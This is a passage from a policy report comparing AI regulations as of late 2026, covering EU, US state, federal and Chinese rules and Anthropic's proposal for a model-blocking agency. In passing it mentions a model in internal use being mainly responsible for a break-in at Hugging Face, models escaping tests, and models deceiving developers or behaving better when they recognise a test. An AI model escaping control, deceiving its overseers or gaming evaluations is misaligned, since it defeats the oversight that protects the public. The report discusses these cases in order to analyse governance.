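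Providers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't sign must meet the contents of its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the safety chapter, signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. Manipulation would include a propaganda campaign run by chatbots, but not a chatbot that mistakenly gives a voter the wrong election date.

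These duties took effect a year before anyone could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

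The rules that would help most against disempowerment don't apply yet. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including helping authorities decide who receives public benefits, so it would cover a system like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal. But an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some organisations will then have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The Act already bans a few extreme practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour.

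### State laws in America

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

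New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027. Both give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, but Illinois shortens this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, including its compulsory audits.

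That support is less surprising given CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign laws up to June 2026. It found that modest bills that match what companies already do had become law, while stricter ones had failed. Even so, California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, which nobody could do when the framework was voluntary. The company can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

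The California law also defines incidents narrowly. It counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused no physical injuries. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but not when they do so in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A company could therefore argue that it didn't have to report such a break-in.

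### Has federal action displaced the state laws?

Congress has so far not overridden state AI laws, and an executive order cannot repeal them. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court, and his administration later proposed a federal law that would override them. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed that plan as a proposal in July. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That probably makes it harder to pass a law that removes state rules without replacing them.

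The federal government has nevertheless restricted models without a licensing law. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give the Commerce Department early versions of their models for testing. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, calls the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's most capable models and GPT-5.6 a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary review of frontier models, but the government kept the details confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* asked Trump in September to publish them. Without published criteria, companies don't know what they have to fix, and the public can't check whether officials treat competitors equally.

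The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is public but voluntary. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on four layers of protection, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking
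- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest

Trump described the accord as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee by the same date. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

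### Consumer law, deepfakes and labels

A company that breaks a promise can still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has often treated companies' false public statements as deception. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. It also required DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 because the company had never tested whether its product was as good as a human lawyer.

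Consumer law is useful because it covers nearly every business and any technology. But the FTC usually acts after the harm, and for a first violation it often can't impose a fine, only an order that leads to a fine if the company breaks it. The law also barely applies to false political claims that aren't used to sell anything. The FTC's chairman helps lead the White House task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so an official who helps supervise the accord would also have to act against a company that broke it.

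Sexual deepfakes are the present harm with the clearest rules. Under the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, anyone who knowingly publishes a real or AI-made intimate image of a person without their consent can go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this. The law does not prohibit the tools that make the images, but the EU will. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU's ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent, or child sexual abuse material, applies from December 2, 2026. In the Grok case, the American law would mainly have helped victims get images taken down, while the European ban is aimed at the company that let users make them.

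Governments regulate AI misinformation mainly by requiring labels. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it. AI-made content must also carry a hidden mark that software can read, though systems already on the market had until December 2 to add one. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a code on how to do this, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

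China has required both visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025. Platforms must also check uploaded files for marks and warn users about content they suspect is AI-made. This goes further than the European rules, because a platform may recognise a fake that a fraudster hasn't labelled. Separate Chinese rules from 2023 forbid public chatbots from producing content that the state considers false or subversive. These rules cover misinformation more broadly than any other instrument discussed here. The danger of such a power is also clearest here, because a state that decides what is false can suppress true criticism.

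| Instrument | Who must comply | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum penalty | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Documentation; risk assessment, security and incident reports for the most powerful | August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Serious misuse, loss of control, large-scale manipulation |
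| EU AI Act, labels | Developers and organisations that use AI | Disclose chatbots and deepfakes, mark AI-made content | August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Misinformation, some fraud |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Developers and organisations that use AI | Risk management, human oversight | December 2, 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Disempowerment by unfair decisions |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | Developers and users of such systems | Do not offer or use them | December 2, 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Misuse |
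| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control |
| Illinois law | Large frontier developers | As in New York, plus outside audits and 24-hour reports in emergencies | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control |
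| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, outside auditor, board oversight | First deadline December 31, 2026 | None | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control |
| US consumer law | Most businesses | No unfair or deceptive practices | Long before AI | Often an order first, then fines for breaking it | Fraud, false advertising, some unfair decisions |
| Take It Down Act | People who publish images, and platforms | Do not publish; remove within 48 hours | May 2025; platforms May 2026 | Up to three years in prison | Misuse |
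| Chinese label rules | AI services and platforms | Visible labels and hidden marks | September 1, 2025 | Depends on other Chinese laws | Misinformation |

### A power to block dangerous models

None of the American laws in the table lets an agency block a frontier model because it failed a safety test. In June 2026 Amodei proposed such a power, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. He had previously supported laws, including SB 53, that only make companies disclose their tests and incidents, because he feared detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He changed his position because he thought those dangers had become clear enough to test for.

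Anthropic published the details as a legislative proposal. As Anthropic (2026) describes it, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. The rules cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.
2. These developers test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They publish a report on those risks every six months.
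3. An independent evaluator examines the models and publishes a review, including any disagreement with the company.
4. A government agency can step in if the reports or reviews are missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.
5. The agency can then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

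Anthropic offers several versions of the last two steps. In one, the agency has to go to court before it can impose anything. In another, it may act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. This would restrain a hostile agency, but it could leave a competent one unable to act if government scientists found a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed.

OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in that plan cannot block a release. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost about $91 million,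 far more than a single fine under the state laws.

### Why only four risks?

Amodei's proposal does not treat misinformation or disempowerment as grounds for blocking a model. Anthropic says it chose harms that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may be stuck with useless rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Anthropic's focus on hard-to-reverse harms is one answer, since waiting is most dangerous when nobody can undo the harm.

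The four risks are also easier to test before a release, at least in part. AISI could observe whether Mythos Preview took over a simulated network, but no comparable test can show whether a model will weaken its users' judgment over five years. This argument is less convincing for misinformation, since researchers have measured how often chatbots answer voting questions wrongly, and for loss of control, since models may recognise a test and behave better in it.

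Free speech is a better reason to leave out misinformation. The US Constitution protects many false statements, especially about politics, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content on those grounds. An agency that could block a model for spreading falsehoods would need an official view on disputed political questions. It could also apply that view to millions of conversations by making a developer change its model before release.

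A broad power would also invite political abuse. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. If an agency could block models for misinformation, a president could use that power against a company whose chatbot criticised him. It would be harder to claim that the same chatbot could build a virus, but officials could still exaggerate a cyber risk to punish a company they disliked. Anthropic therefore wants the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. It also wants developers to have a quick appeal to the courts. These protections would improve on the June 2026 restrictions, which rested on criteria that outsiders could not read.

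### Objections to the proposal

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. The thresholds weaken this objection, because a start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt. But this also means a small company could train a dangerous model and publish its parameters without having to submit it for evaluation.

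Capture could also happen later, through the evaluators. If developers choose and pay them, the most lenient evaluator may get the most work. In aviation, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, rating them and assigning the best ones at random. These ideas are sensible, but the proposal presents them as options rather than firm requirements.

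People who put present harms first object instead that an image generator that undresses women could pass all four tests. Supporters can reply that it needs a different law, and Amodei does propose separate measures against some forms of disempowerment, such as limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic also wants states to remain free to regulate everything the federal law does not cover. This division is fair if legislators pass both kinds of law, but voters will have reason to complain if only the one about catastrophes passes.

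Anthropic's proposal could weaken some protection that states already offer. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the company opposes overriding state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. But Anthropic judges rigour by its own proposal, which gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while Illinois will give them 72 hours at most. A federal law could meet Anthropic's standard, replace Illinois's reporting rules and give developers five times as long to report.

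### Models that never leave the company

An agency that can only block releases cannot stop a developer from using a model internally, and a model in internal use was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Anthropic's proposal would extend its risk reports to internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. In both cases the government would learn about the danger but would not clearly have the power to stop the company from running the model. China's rules for chatbots exempt models that are not offered to the public.

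The EU AI Act's duties depend on whether a company has placed a model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes models that a company uses only internally, if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the law. The public might then learn of an escape only if the company chose to disclose it.

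The AI Office can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but the order doesn't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. No instrument in the table covers a chatbot that flatters its users until they stop trusting their own judgment, unless the developer has lied about the product or the effect amounts to harmful manipulation.

### Enforcement so far

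The AI Office has moved faster than many regulators do with a new law. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Mills dates the requests to September 1 and says they went to more than 30 companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the two companies had volunteered documents that the office found insufficient. By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

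The EU can question developers more easily than it can check their answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the new powers began. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. National authorities, which will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had reported setting up a single contact point. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers warned that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

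There is less to judge in America, because the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect and the accord's first deadline has not passed. Even if officials enforce the state laws strictly, the fines may be too small to deter developers. A developer that saved $50 million by skipping a month of safety work and then paid $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois would still be $47 million better off. A European fine of 3% of turnover could change that calculation, but the AI Office has not yet imposed one on the provider of a general-purpose model. The office could open its first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).
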